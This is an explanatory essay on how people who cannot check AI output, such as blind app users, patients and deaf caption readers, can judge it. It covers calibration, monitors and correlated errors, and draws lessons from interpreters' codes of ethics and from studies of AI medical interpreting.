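# Overseeing AI output when the person relying on it cannot check it

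## Why some people cannot check what an AI system tells them

Blind people and people with low vision use phone apps that describe photographs. The user points the camera at a letter, a tin or a pill bottle, hears a description, and can then ask questions about it. One participant in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025) needed medicine and asked such an app how much Tylenol, a common painkiller, to take. If the answer were wrong, a sighted person could check it against the label, but a blind person would hear a sentence that sounds just like a correct answer.

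For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and followed each of them for two weeks in late 2024. The app confused 100 mg with 200 mg, and got addresses and cooking times wrong. It gave false information in its answers to 122 (22.2%) of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs. Participants still rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5. Newer models probably misread fewer labels, but a lower error rate does not show the user which answers are wrong.

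The *source* is what the output should convey, such as an image, speech or a text in another language. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, which someone with full access to the source would use to judge the output. The *relying person* acts on the output but cannot compare it with the source.

### Three positions

The blind user has the output but cannot check it against the source. The same is true of a patient with a machine-translated leaflet who cannot read the English original, and of a deaf viewer who reads automatic captions. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) asked 216 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers to rate captions on clips from live television, and compared the ratings with the word error rate (words substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken). The ratings followed the error rate fairly closely for the broadcasters'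 own captions, with a correlation of −0.69, but less closely for automatic captions, with a correlation of −0.39. Part of the explanation may be that viewers do not notice a wrong word when it is plausible. But they may also care about things that the word error rate does not measure, so the weaker correlation does not show how many errors they overlooked.

A doctor who writes instructions in English and uses software to translate them into Spanish is in the opposite position. The doctor understands the source but cannot read the translation. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish whether translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to pass on to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Both the sender and the recipient rely on such a translation, but the sender decides whether to share it and the recipient would be hurt by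 a mistake.

When two people talk through a machine interpreter, each usually understands only one of the languages, so neither can check the translation. They may discover a mistake when a reply makes no sense, or they may carry on without noticing. *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues, 2025) covers 14 online meetings in which pairs of people with different languages talked through automatic translation. Two annotators marked 222 misunderstandings, with any that both marked counted twice, and attributed somewhat more than a third to translation errors. In 43% of the 222, nothing in the speakers' reactions showed that they had noticed. The translation software was weak by present standards. In the simulated text conversations in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama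 and Oh, 2026), a larger version of the same translation model met 45% of the criteria for a successful exchange, while setups with recent language models met 92–94%. Misunderstandings are therefore probably rarer now, but neither study measured whether speakers notice a larger share of those that remain.

### Missing access and missing skill

Most of these people could check the AI's output if they had the information in a form they could use. A blind pharmacist, for example, would notice a wrong dose at once if the label were in braille. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about blind users who treat AI descriptions as more reliable than they are. It blames systems that offer no accessible way to find errors, rather than the users' judgement.

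Limited access also limits which questions a person can think to ask. Kim and colleagues had ten blind and low-vision people rebuild 3D models in clay from spoken descriptions and then request a change to the design. The descriptions gave them a general impression, but to specify a change they needed to know about features they had not known to ask about. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people. The error they encountered most often in product descriptions was the omission of something critical, such as the brand or the ingredients, from an otherwise accurate description.

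Other people can see both the source and the output but lack the skill to judge them, like a manager who has to approve a mathematical proof. Helping them takes an expert, and for the hardest tasks there may be none, whereas almost any sighted passer-by can settle the matter in seconds for someone who lacks only access. The language cases fall somewhere between. The doctor could learn Spanish, so the gap is in a sense one of skill, but a great many people have that skill, and a bilingual colleague can compare the two texts much as the passer-by would.

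Research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks too hard for the supervisor to judge, mostly concerns supervisors who lack the relevant skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which covers systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise attributes part of the difficulty to AI agents working outside the reviewer's expertise.

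### Learning from errors that nobody notices

People can learn from experience how far to trust a system only if they notice its errors. If a hypothetical app is wrong on a fifth of questions and its user notices a quarter of those errors, it will seem to the user to be wrong one time in twenty.

In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, low trust ratings typically followed wrong answers that the user had immediately tested by acting on them or asking a sighted person. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The app answered no, but a friend who happened to be nearby saw the mould. Without the friend, the participant would have counted the answer as correct. Another participant gradually stopped cross-checking as they received more answers that seemed accurate. Chance also exposed an error in the survey by Garg and colleagues, where 39 of the 86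 respondents mostly or almost always relied on AI alone to read medicine labels. One respondent discovered a mistake only because a prescription seemed to be lasting too long, and a call to the pharmacy cleared it up.

Users who notice an error may still misjudge its cause. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people and found that they tended to blame their own photography when an app got something wrong, citing bad light or holding the phone too close. They were probably right sometimes, but they could not tell whether the photograph was bad or the app had misread a good one. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) uses the term "epistemic dependence" for situations in which people cannot verify a system's output and must base their trust on what they can observe, such as how the system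 communicates.

The best controlled evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser, usually an AI, and could then change their answers. Some had an AI adviser that was always right, others one that was always wrong. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without the correct answers, they followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and Jones and colleagues count the two as equally persuasive. Trust tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of error. The AI advisers were instructed to persuade, which captioning software is not, so the percentages will not apply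 to it. But the experiments were easier than real life in one respect, because participants could reason about the questions themselves.

### Three substitutes for the comparison

A person who cannot compare an AI system's output with the source needs another way to judge it. A *proxy check* is an indirect test that the person can do without making that comparison. One of the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed scans the barcode on a tin to see whether it agrees with the app's description, and a doctor can have a translation translated back into English. A *confidence display* is any signal to the user of how likely all or part of an output is to be right, such as a percentage, an underlined word or a "probably". A *secondary monitor* is a second person or system that checks the output for the user, such as a bilingual reviewer or another AI model. A proxy check takes the user's time,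 while a monitor takes someone else's time or costs money.

A confidence display needs *calibration*, which means that its stated confidence matches how often the output is right. Of a hundred captions marked 90% certain, about ninety should be right. But calibration is not enough, because software that is right on 95% of sentences can print "95%" beside every one and be perfectly calibrated without helping users find the wrong ones. Users also do not easily notice poor calibration. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), 76% of participants who had help judging an AI system's stated confidence recognised that it was too low, a significantly larger share than among participants without help.

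Users can err by accepting wrong output (*over-reliance*) or by rejecting correct output (*under-reliance*). *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) also calls these errors misuse and disuse, and sets the goal of trust that matches what the system can do in the conditions at hand. A warning that makes people doubt everything will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. This can also be harmful, since someone who rejects a correct reading of a medicine label may go without the medicine.

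### How much a second opinion catches

Some arithmetic helps in judging monitors. The figures in the next two examples are hypothetical. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

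The monitor catches four in five errors, but only 40 of its 135 flags (30%) mark real errors. Among the 865 outputs it does not flag, 10 errors remain, or 1.2%, compared with 5% before monitoring. To get that benefit, someone has to check the 135 flagged outputs and correct those that are wrong, because a flag marks only a possible error and does not supply the right answer. The proportion of flags that mark real errors also depends on the system being monitored. If the system improves until only 10 in 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same monitor raises 107 flags, of which 8 mark real errors, and people may well start to ignore it.

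Čechovič and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since superseded, to search English versions of their meetings for misunderstandings. It found 77% of them, and 47% of its flags were correct.

In the second example, two systems do the same job, and a user or monitor can take their agreement as a good sign. Comparing them does not reveal a *shared error*, which is a mistake that both systems make. Each system errs on 5% of items. If their errors are independent, both err on 0.25% of items (5% of 5%), and a comparison exposes at least 95% of the first system's errors. If the second system instead errs on half of the items that the first gets wrong, both err on 2.5% of items, ten times as many, and up to half of the first system's errors can go undetected.

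Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two systems that judge whether claims are true. The rate at which both err is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Independent errors make ρ zero. The less fortunate case above corresponds to a ρ of about 0.47.

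Real models' errors are far from independent. On a test of Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to nearly every question. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models make errors that are more alike than those of weaker models.

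Taking the second system from a different developer may add little protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on written claims, using simple classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. With images, a poor photograph can also cause shared errors. Garg and colleagues show six blurred, tilted or badly framed pictures of household products, all recognisable to sighted people, and none of the four models they tested identified the products fully and accurately.

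## What interpreters' codes of ethics require

Long before AI, people relied on output they could not check. A Spanish-speaking witness and an English-speaking judge, for example, depend on an interpreter, and often nobody else in the room knows both languages. The interpreting profession has responded mainly with codes of ethics, which set out what interpreters owe to people who cannot judge their work.

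The three most relevant American codes are a model code for court interpreters, the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) code for interpreters in hospitals and clinics, and the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf (RID) code for sign language interpreters.

### The model code for courts

The *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary* is a template that states and local courts can adopt. Each of its ten canons is a short rule, and most have a commentary.

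Canon 1 requires interpreters to render everything completely and accurately, without adding, omitting, altering or explaining anything. This includes speech that is obscene, rambling or incoherent, and even apparent misstatements. The rule preserves one of the few clues that listeners have, since a judge can ask about a contradiction in a witness's answer only if the interpreter leaves it in. Interpreters must also correct any of their own errors that they discover during the proceeding, and should consider challenges to their work objectively.

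Canon 2 requires interpreters to state their certifications, training and experience truthfully. A court that cannot tell good interpreting from bad has to rely on credentials. Under the commentary, an interpreter who accepts a case is also claiming to be competent for it.

Canon 3, on impartiality, requires interpreters to disclose conflicts of interest. They should not serve if they are related to a party, have a financial stake in the case or have already worked for the police on it. An interpreter who wanted to help one side could soften a damaging answer without anyone noticing, so the canon excludes people who have a reason to do so.

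Canon 7 limits interpreters to interpreting. They may not give legal advice or personal opinions, but they may speak up to ask for a repetition, slow a speaker down or correct themselves. When they do, they should make clear that they are speaking for themselves, because a listener would otherwise take the interpreter's words for the witness's.

Canon 8 requires interpreters to assess their performance at all times and to report any reservation to the court immediately. The commentary mentions noisy rooms, fast speakers, unfamiliar terminology, fatigue and personal bias. Such a report works rather like a confidence display, but it can convey only the doubts the interpreter has.

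Canon 4, however, discourages interpreters from making corrections or asking for repetition, because it requires them to be as unobtrusive as possible and doing either draws attention to them. Canon 6 also bars them from commenting publicly on their cases, so an interpreter who has doubts about a rendering can raise them with the court but not with the press.

### The health care and sign language codes

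NCIHC still lists the *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care* (Ruschke, Bidar-Sielaff and colleagues, 2004) as the code in force. Its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) gives the practical detail in 32 standards, each with an example. Most of the duties match those of court interpreters. An interpreter who has left out an important word should correct the mistake as soon as possible, and one who has not understood should say so to everyone present. Interpreters should also admit the limits of their skill. If a doctor wants a surgery consent form read aloud in Spanish, an interpreter who is not good at translating on sight should ask the doctor to explain the form and then interpret the explanation.

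Health care interpreters have more freedom to step in than court interpreters. They may point out a cultural misunderstanding, for example when a doctor prescribes pills to a patient who is fasting. They may also speak out to prevent serious harm, such as when a doctor overlooks a life-threatening allergy.

NCIHC's *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* was still a draft in July 2026. According to NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code*, interpreters should use the revised code as a basis for judgement and not as a list of rigid rules. This change affects how they correct their mistakes. In NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, which accompanies the draft, interpreters monitor themselves for errors and then decide when and how to correct those that affect the meaning or purpose of the conversation. This avoids trivial interruptions, but it also lets the interpreter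 decide which mistakes the patient and the doctor will hear about, and they cannot review that decision.

Sign language interpreters follow the *Code of Professional Conduct*, which RID shares with the National Association of the Deaf (NAD). Its guidance on accuracy requires them to convey the content and spirit of the message and to correct errors discreetly and promptly. This emphasis on discretion differs from the health care standards, which require interpreters to be open about anything they do beyond interpreting. A discreet correction is less disruptive, but a listener might not realize that the earlier version was wrong.

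### Duties before, during and after

The duties in the three codes, and the testing and discipline that support them, take effect at different times. Each makes up for something the listener cannot do.

| When | Duty | What the listener cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Pass a test | Judge the interpreter's skill from the output |
| Before | State qualifications truthfully and disclose conflicts | Hear incompetence or bias in a fluent rendering |
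| During | Ask for a repetition or an explanation | Notice that the interpreter guessed |
| During | Announce one's own interventions | Separate the interpreter's words from the speaker's |
| During | Report fatigue, noise or unfamiliar terms | Notice that quality is falling |
| During or after | Correct errors, in court on the record | Compare the rendering with the source |
| After | Answer complaints and accept discipline | Keep track of an interpreter's errors over time |

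A test lets people who know both languages compare an interpretation with the original. Arkansas has one for sign language interpreters, described in the Arkansas Division of Workforce Services' *QAST Handbook 2025* (2025). Candidates first take a written test of 50 questions on interpreting and on RID's code, and need 42 correct answers (84%) to go on. They then perform in front of three trained evaluators, who include hearing interpreters and a deaf consumer. The performance tests accuracy, which the written test can't establish because a candidate can know the code by heart and still misunderstand a signed sentence. But the evaluators see only a sample of the candidate's work, done when the candidate knew people were watching.

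Under RID's *EPS Policy and Enforcement Procedures* (2024), certified interpreters must continuously meet professional standards, and RID hears complaints against those who do not. Its revised system took effect in June 2023, and *EPS Reform* describes it as an additional layer of protection. But people can only complain about problems they notice. In NAD's *Updating the Code of Professional Conduct*, the grievances deaf people bring to the association mostly concern things they can see for themselves, such as interpreters who promote themselves online or become their deaf clients' supervisors. Some also complain that they cannot communicate effectively through a hospital's interpreters. A deaf patient can tell when an interpreter's signing makes no sense, but would probably not know to complain if the signing was clear and gave the wrong dose.

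### A misrendered date

Suppose a tenant testifies in Spanish that he paid his rent on the thirteenth of June (*trece*), and the interpreter says "June third" (*tres*). Both dates are plausible, so the hearing continues. Ten minutes later the interpreter glances at her notes and sees a 13.

She asks to address the court, makes clear that she is speaking for herself, and explains that the witness said 13 June and that she gave the date as 3 June. If she only used the right date from then on, the judge would hear two dates and might conclude that the tenant had changed his story. Canon 1 requires the correction, and Canon 7 allows her to interrupt to make it. She should also tell the tenant in Spanish what she told the judge, since the commentary aims to put him on an equal footing with people who understand English. If her notes are unclear, she asks for the witness to repeat the date instead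 of choosing the likelier one.

The correction takes a minute or two and causes some embarrassment. It may not undo all the effects of the error, because the lawyers may have based several questions on the wrong date and would then have to decide whether to ask them again.

Under the 2005 standards, a clinic interpreter who gets an appointment date wrong should correct it promptly. NCIHC's draft suggests saying that "the interpreter made a mistake" and then giving the corrected version.

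If the interpreter never looks at her notes, the error will probably stand, because the tenant heard only his own Spanish and the judge heard an ordinary English sentence. If a lawyer then asks about "June third", the interpreter has to put that date into Spanish, and the tenant may object that he never said it. This works much like a back-translation, but it depends on a lawyer happening to ask about the date.

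### Partners and check interpreters

A second interpreter can also monitor the first. In team interpreting, two interpreters take turns, and the one who is not speaking supports the other. In court, a party can hire a check interpreter (or monitor interpreter), who listens to the official interpreter and alerts that party's lawyer to errors.

NAJIT (2026), the US association of court interpreters and translators, wants interpreters to work in teams at any legal proceeding that may need more than 30 minutes of continuous simultaneous interpreting, where the interpreter talks at the same time as the speaker. The threshold is 60 minutes for consecutive interpreting, where the speaker pauses for the interpreter. The partners might swap every 15 to 20 minutes and agree beforehand on hand signals, including one for "a correction may be needed". American Sign Language interpreters have worked in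 pairs for decades, but many courts still do not provide teams for spoken languages.

An earlier position paper, NAJIT (2016), describes the supporting interpreter as a safety net who confirms names and numbers and can correct the interpretation. A supporting interpreter might have caught the tenant's date within seconds. But in the same paper, the supporting interpreter also looks up vocabulary and deals with equipment problems, and may well miss a number while searching for a legal term.

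The court normally pays for the second interpreter. NAJIT's 2026 guidelines advise courts to weigh that expense against the cost of appeals and mistrials. A party that wants a check interpreter has to pay for one itself, and many of the people who need one cannot afford it. A check interpreter also has a reason to report only the errors that hurt the party that hired them. If both sides hire one, their biases may offset each other, although an error that neither side minds could still go uncorrected.

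NAJIT objects to the related practice of giving each party its own interpreter instead of a shared team. It argues that these interpreters serve the party instead of the court. An error by one of them also affects only that party's record. The objection does not fully apply to check interpreters, who listen to the official rendering and do not supply their own.

Published counts of the errors that partners or check interpreters catch are hard to find. The research NAJIT cites for its time limits is about fatigue, so it is more direct evidence for taking turns than for having a partner listen.

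In at least one case, an error got past a whole interpreting team. Tuck (2010), in a law review comment, discusses a murder trial in which a deaf witness had only minimal language skills. Such witnesses often communicate through mime and improvised gestures. A deaf interpreter works out what they mean and signs it to a hearing interpreter, who puts it into English. The witness testified that the victim's girlfriend had been asleep, but the team interpreted this as the witness saying that she herself had been asleep. According to Tuck, the hearing interpreter would probably not understand such gestures directly. The hearing interpreter therefore depends on the deaf interpreter's output, just as the judge does, and is poorly placed to monitor it.

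### How many errors interpreters make

The best-known counts of interpreting errors come from recordings of medical visits. In a 2003 study, Glenn Flores and colleagues transcribed 13 visits to a children's clinic in which someone interpreted between English and Spanish. They found 396 errors, about 31 per visit, and judged that 63% of them could have affected the child's care. The proportion was 53% for errors by hospital interpreters and 77% for errors by untrained ones, who included nurses, social workers and an 11-year-old sibling.

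In a later, larger study, *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences*, Flores, Abreu and colleagues (2012) analysed recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. They counted 1,884 errors, or about 33 per visit, and classed 18% as potentially harmful. The review *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* breaks the errors down by type, including "false fluency", which means using a wrong word or one that does not exist in the language.

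| | Professional interpreter | Untrained interpreter | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Share of errors with potential clinical consequences | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| Share of errors that were omissions | 41.9% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| Share of errors that were false fluency | 13.6% | 31.6% | 35.9% |

Where there was no interpreter, the errors presumably came from doctors and families getting by in each other's languages.

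Professional interpreters do better in both studies, but the share of their errors that could cause harm is 53% in one and 12% in the other. The settings differed, and judging what might cause harm is partly subjective, so the comparisons within each study are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

In the 2012 study, the gap between professionals with more and less training was larger than the gap between professionals and everyone else. Those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, and 2% of their errors were potentially harmful. For those with less training, the figures were 33 errors and 12%. Multiplying each median by its percentage is crude, but it suggests about one potentially harmful error in every four visits for the better-trained group and about four per visit for the others. The two groups covered only 20 visits between them, so a larger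 study could easily produce different numbers. The interpreters were also not randomly assigned to training, so some of the difference may reflect who chooses to train.

Years of experience made no significant difference, which is consistent with interpreters rarely finding out about their mistakes. In training, they get feedback from someone who knows both languages, but a patient and a doctor who cannot check the interpretation can give them little.

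These results are better evidence about training than about codes of ethics. Untrained interpreters have usually not signed up to any code, but they also differ from professionals in many other ways. The headline counts also do not show how many errors the interpreters noticed and corrected, which would be the most direct test of the duty to correct. The counts do show why NCIHC's draft lets interpreters use judgement about corrections. Even a well-trained interpreter would exhaust a worried parent by announcing every one of a dozen errors, most of which would not matter.

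### Errors that the interpreter does not notice

However, interpreters can correct only the mistakes they notice. False fluency is the clearest example of a mistake they can miss. An interpreter who believes a wrong word is right has no reason to hesitate, ask or report a reservation, and so can follow the code in good faith while misleading everyone.

Fatigue creates the same problem in interpreters who know the right word. NAJIT's *Team Interpreting is a Matter of Due Process* states that mental fatigue sets in after 45 minutes to two hours of simultaneous interpreting, depending on the conditions. It also cites a 1998 pilot study by Barbara Moser-Mercer and colleagues that recommended a limit of about 40 minutes for an interpreter working alone. According to NAJIT's *When Perception is not a Reality*, tired interpreters may take half an hour to realise that their work is getting worse.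 The duty to report fatigue is therefore least dependable when interpreters are tired, which is when listeners most need it.

Defenders of the codes can reply that self-monitoring was always meant to work alongside other safeguards. Testing should keep out people who do not know the words, and a partner should catch the mistakes of interpreters who pass. Fixed time limits also help, because the interpreters swap whether or not the active one feels tired. I would put more weight on testing than on partners and time limits, if only because the 2012 figures on training give it some support.

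The case for partners rests on plausible reasoning and the experience of sign language interpreters, but there are no comparable numbers for it. Both safeguards also depend on somebody providing them, and 37 of the 57 emergency visits did not have even one professional interpreter.

An interpreting error can be harder to repair if nobody notices it in time, because the law generally requires parties to object soon after it happens. Tuck points out that they may not realise there is anything to object to. For deaf witnesses with minimal language skills, Tuck proposes questioning the witness on video without the jury. Each side could then study the recording and propose corrections, and the jury would see the testimony with the corrected interpretation. The recording would preserve the original testimony, so someone who understands it could compare it with the interpretation later, without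 time pressure. This would also mean paying for that person's time and delaying the testimony. A court might accept that for a murder trial, but a hospital could hardly do the same in an emergency.

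## Live AI interpreting in hospitals

An emergency department that cannot wait for an interpreter may turn to software. Haynes (2026) reports in *AI and Language Access in Health Care* that 6.4 million Californians speak English less than "very well", and describes a growing market for systems that translate a doctor's English aloud into the patient's language within seconds. Google Translate does this for free on a phone. Without a human interpreter, there may be nobody present who understands both sides of the conversation.

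### From one voice to another

Most of these systems work in three steps. Speech recognition turns the doctor's words into text, a translation model converts it into the patient's language, and a speech synthesiser reads the translation aloud. LingualAI, an app developed at UTHealth Houston, a university health centre, adds a step before translation that refines the text using the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary.

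In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe how each step can fail. Background noise, accents and unfinished sentences cause recognition errors. Ambiguous terms can be mishandled during refinement or translation, and the synthesiser may pause or put the stress in the wrong place. Each step relies on the output of the one before, so a misheard word can still end up in a fluent sentence.

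*Wearable Real‐Time Translation in Rhinology* (Anisman, Pudik and colleagues, 2026) tested Apple's AirPods and Meta's smart glasses in mock visits to a nose specialist. In the translations, "liver disease" became "liberty disease", and "blowing your nose" became "blowing with wind". A patient would probably question these phrases because they make no sense. But in another sentence the device missed the word "not" and reversed an instruction, which a patient would have little reason to question.

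A translator can correct a written leaflet before the patient sees it. Haynes points out that live interpreting leaves no time for this. LingualAI takes an average of 9.7 seconds to turn one person's speech into speech in the other language. A bilingual reviewer who approved each sentence first would have to listen to both versions while everyone waited, so that person could just as well interpret instead.

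The speakers can check part of the interpreting process themselves. LingualAI shows a running transcript on the screen, so a doctor who reads it might notice that a "not" is missing from the English. This checks only the speech recognition, and the doctor has to look at the screen instead of the patient.

### Three tests of accuracy

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with human interpreters on 14 passages of doctors' speech, averaging 78.5 words, from recordings of real outpatient visits. A researcher read each passage aloud to the app, while the interpreters worked from the original recordings. The passages were translated into six languages, giving 84 renderings from the app and 84 from the interpreters. Professional translators who had not seen the original passages then translated the renderings back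 into English, and researchers compared the results with the originals. A clinician who did not know which renderings came from the app judged whether the mistakes mattered medically.

The app made clinically significant errors in 28 renderings (33.3%) and the interpreters in 4 (4.8%).

| Language | App: renderings with a clinical error, out of 14 | Interpreter: renderings with a clinical error, out of 14 |
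|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

In one rendering, "every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "if you don't have a headache every morning", which could lead a patient to take a medicine on the wrong days.

The gap between the app and the interpreters is large, but the details are less certain. Three of the interpreters' four errors came from a single Amharic interpreter. The interpreters had taken four-week courses and none held national certification, so more experienced ones might have done better. Any mistake in translating a rendering back counts against the app or interpreter that produced it. The published test statistic implies that the app also made errors on all four passages that the interpreters got wrong. Those passages may have been hard for anyone, or the person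 translating them back may have made mistakes on both versions. The app's Burmese counts also contain an unexplained discrepancy. They list eight clinically wrong renderings but only four linguistically wrong ones, although the clinician reviewed only renderings with a linguistic error. The linguistic count may leave out renderings marked "partially wrong".

Singh and colleagues had native speakers act out three scripted visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, with 33 lines in all. LingualAI and two certified interpreters translated every line between English and Spanish. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings from 1 to 5 without being told which came from LingualAI. LingualAI counted as "non-inferior" on a measure if the upper end of the confidence interval for the interpreters' lead was below 0.30 points.

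| Measure | Interpreters | LingualAI | Upper end of the interpreters' lead | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 4.81 | 4.75 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 4.82 | 4.70 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 4.87 | 4.73 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Clarity | 4.88 | 4.36 | 0.72 | No |
| Fluency | 4.86 | 3.72 | 1.49 | No |
| Confidence in clinical use | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.84 | No |

These ratings are less precise than they look. The clinicians agreed with each other only modestly, and eight took part for the first script but only four for the third. When Singh and colleagues applied a stricter margin of 0.20 points to the first two scripts, LingualAI passed only on terminology. The developers' own university ran the test. However, some raters may have recognised the synthetic voice, which would probably have lowered LingualAI's scores.

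Averages can also hide rare but dangerous mistakes, which is a more serious problem for judging safety. A system that scored 5 on 32 lines and 1 on the remaining line would average 4.88, which is above the interpreters' score for meaning.

Anisman and colleagues found that in 116 Spanish sentences, the AirPods made two errors that could have affected care and the glasses made seven. In 91 Mandarin sentences, the AirPods made nine. The researchers timed the human interpreter but did not grade the interpreter's work, so the study cannot show whether a person would have done better.

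### Why the results differ

The AirPods made clinically significant errors in 1.7% of Spanish sentences, while Google Translate made them in 14.3% of Spanish passages. Much of this difference may arise because one rate counts sentences and the other counts passages. If a passage contains about five sentences and errors are independent, an error rate of 1.7% per sentence would put an error in about 8% of passages. The remaining gap could easily be chance, since the Google figure represents two passages out of 14.

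Feinberg and colleagues also kept the "ums" and tangled sentences of real consultations, whereas the other two studies used scripts and good recording conditions. The studies tested different products too, so none of the three results describes AI interpreting in general. Haynes, whose survey of vendors draws on interviews and company materials, reports that another system, Opalite, had better translation quality than certified interpreters in a study with Johns Hopkins Medicine.

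Language probably matters most. Feinberg and colleagues found clinical errors in 14.3% of the app's Spanish and Vietnamese renderings and 42.9% of those in the other four languages. LingualAI's results cover only English and Spanish, so it could perform much worse in Burmese. A hospital that tests a system only in Spanish and then turns on every available language has little idea how well it works in most of them.

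### What patients can judge

*Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care*, a study by researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham and elsewhere, looked at patients' preferences. According to Mass General Brigham's summary of the same title (2026), 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients watched simulated consultations after an operation, some with an AI interpreter and some with a human interpreter on video, and then discussed both in interviews. The AI was No Barrier, a commercial product (Pennic, *NEJM Catalyst Study Validates No Barrier's Hybrid AI-Human Model*, 2026).

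The patients liked the AI for its speed, convenience and privacy in routine conversations. They preferred a human interpreter for emotional or high-stakes conversations, since humans seemed more empathetic and better at cultural nuance. They worried that AI would not handle dialects well, but they also worried about delays and inaccuracy with video interpreters.

Patients are the best judges of whether a voice is clear, whether they feel comfortable and whether they waited too long, but they cannot judge accuracy in the same way. The study of No Barrier's combination of AI and human interpreters supports offering patients a choice, but it did not measure how often either interpreter was right, even though Pennic wrote in a headline that it "validates" the combination.

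An AI interpreter's fluency doesn't always match its accuracy. LingualAI scored well on meaning and poorly on fluency, so patients who judged it by its voice might trust it too little. If the developers improved only the voice, those patients would trust it more, though it would be no more accurate. The review *Beyond translation* reports that even imperfect AI interpreting often reassures patients, while clinicians worry about errors. Reassurance can help a frightened patient, but it can also stop people from asking questions.

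Doctors can get some evidence of accuracy from teach-back, in which patients repeat the instructions in their own words. Feinberg and colleagues recommend it even with human interpreters. When an app translates the patient's answer for the doctor, teach-back works much like a back-translation. It would probably have exposed the error in the headache instruction. But translating the answer back can also hide an error. If the app translates "cyst" as the patient's word for "swelling", it may translate that word back as "cyst", and the doctor will hear the right answer even though the patient has misunderstood.

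### The interpreter's duties without an interpreter

Professional codes require interpreters to ask for a repetition when they have not understood. In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, Lopez Vera (2026) mainly contrasts interpreters, who can ask for clarification or express doubt, with AI output, which sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. This contrast does not fit every product. Singh and colleagues write that LingualAI monitors signals of its own confidence and can call in an interpreter, but their study did not test this feature, so it is unclear how many errors it would catch.

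Human interpreters must also admit the limits of their skill and turn down work that is beyond them. Google Translate was available for Burmese just as it was for Spanish, even though it made a clinical error in more than half of the Burmese passages. Someone at the hospital has to decide which languages to allow, and needs test results for each one to do so.

A human interpreter may realise ten minutes later that a date was wrong and go back to correct it. LingualAI uses earlier conversation to help interpret the next sentence, but none of the five steps that Singh and colleagues describe revisits a sentence the patient has already heard. Interpreting errors may also remain in the medical notes after the visit. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested software that writes these notes from spoken consultations. In simulated English and Spanish visits, the software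 copied interpreters' errors into the notes, where another doctor might later mistake them for what the patient said.

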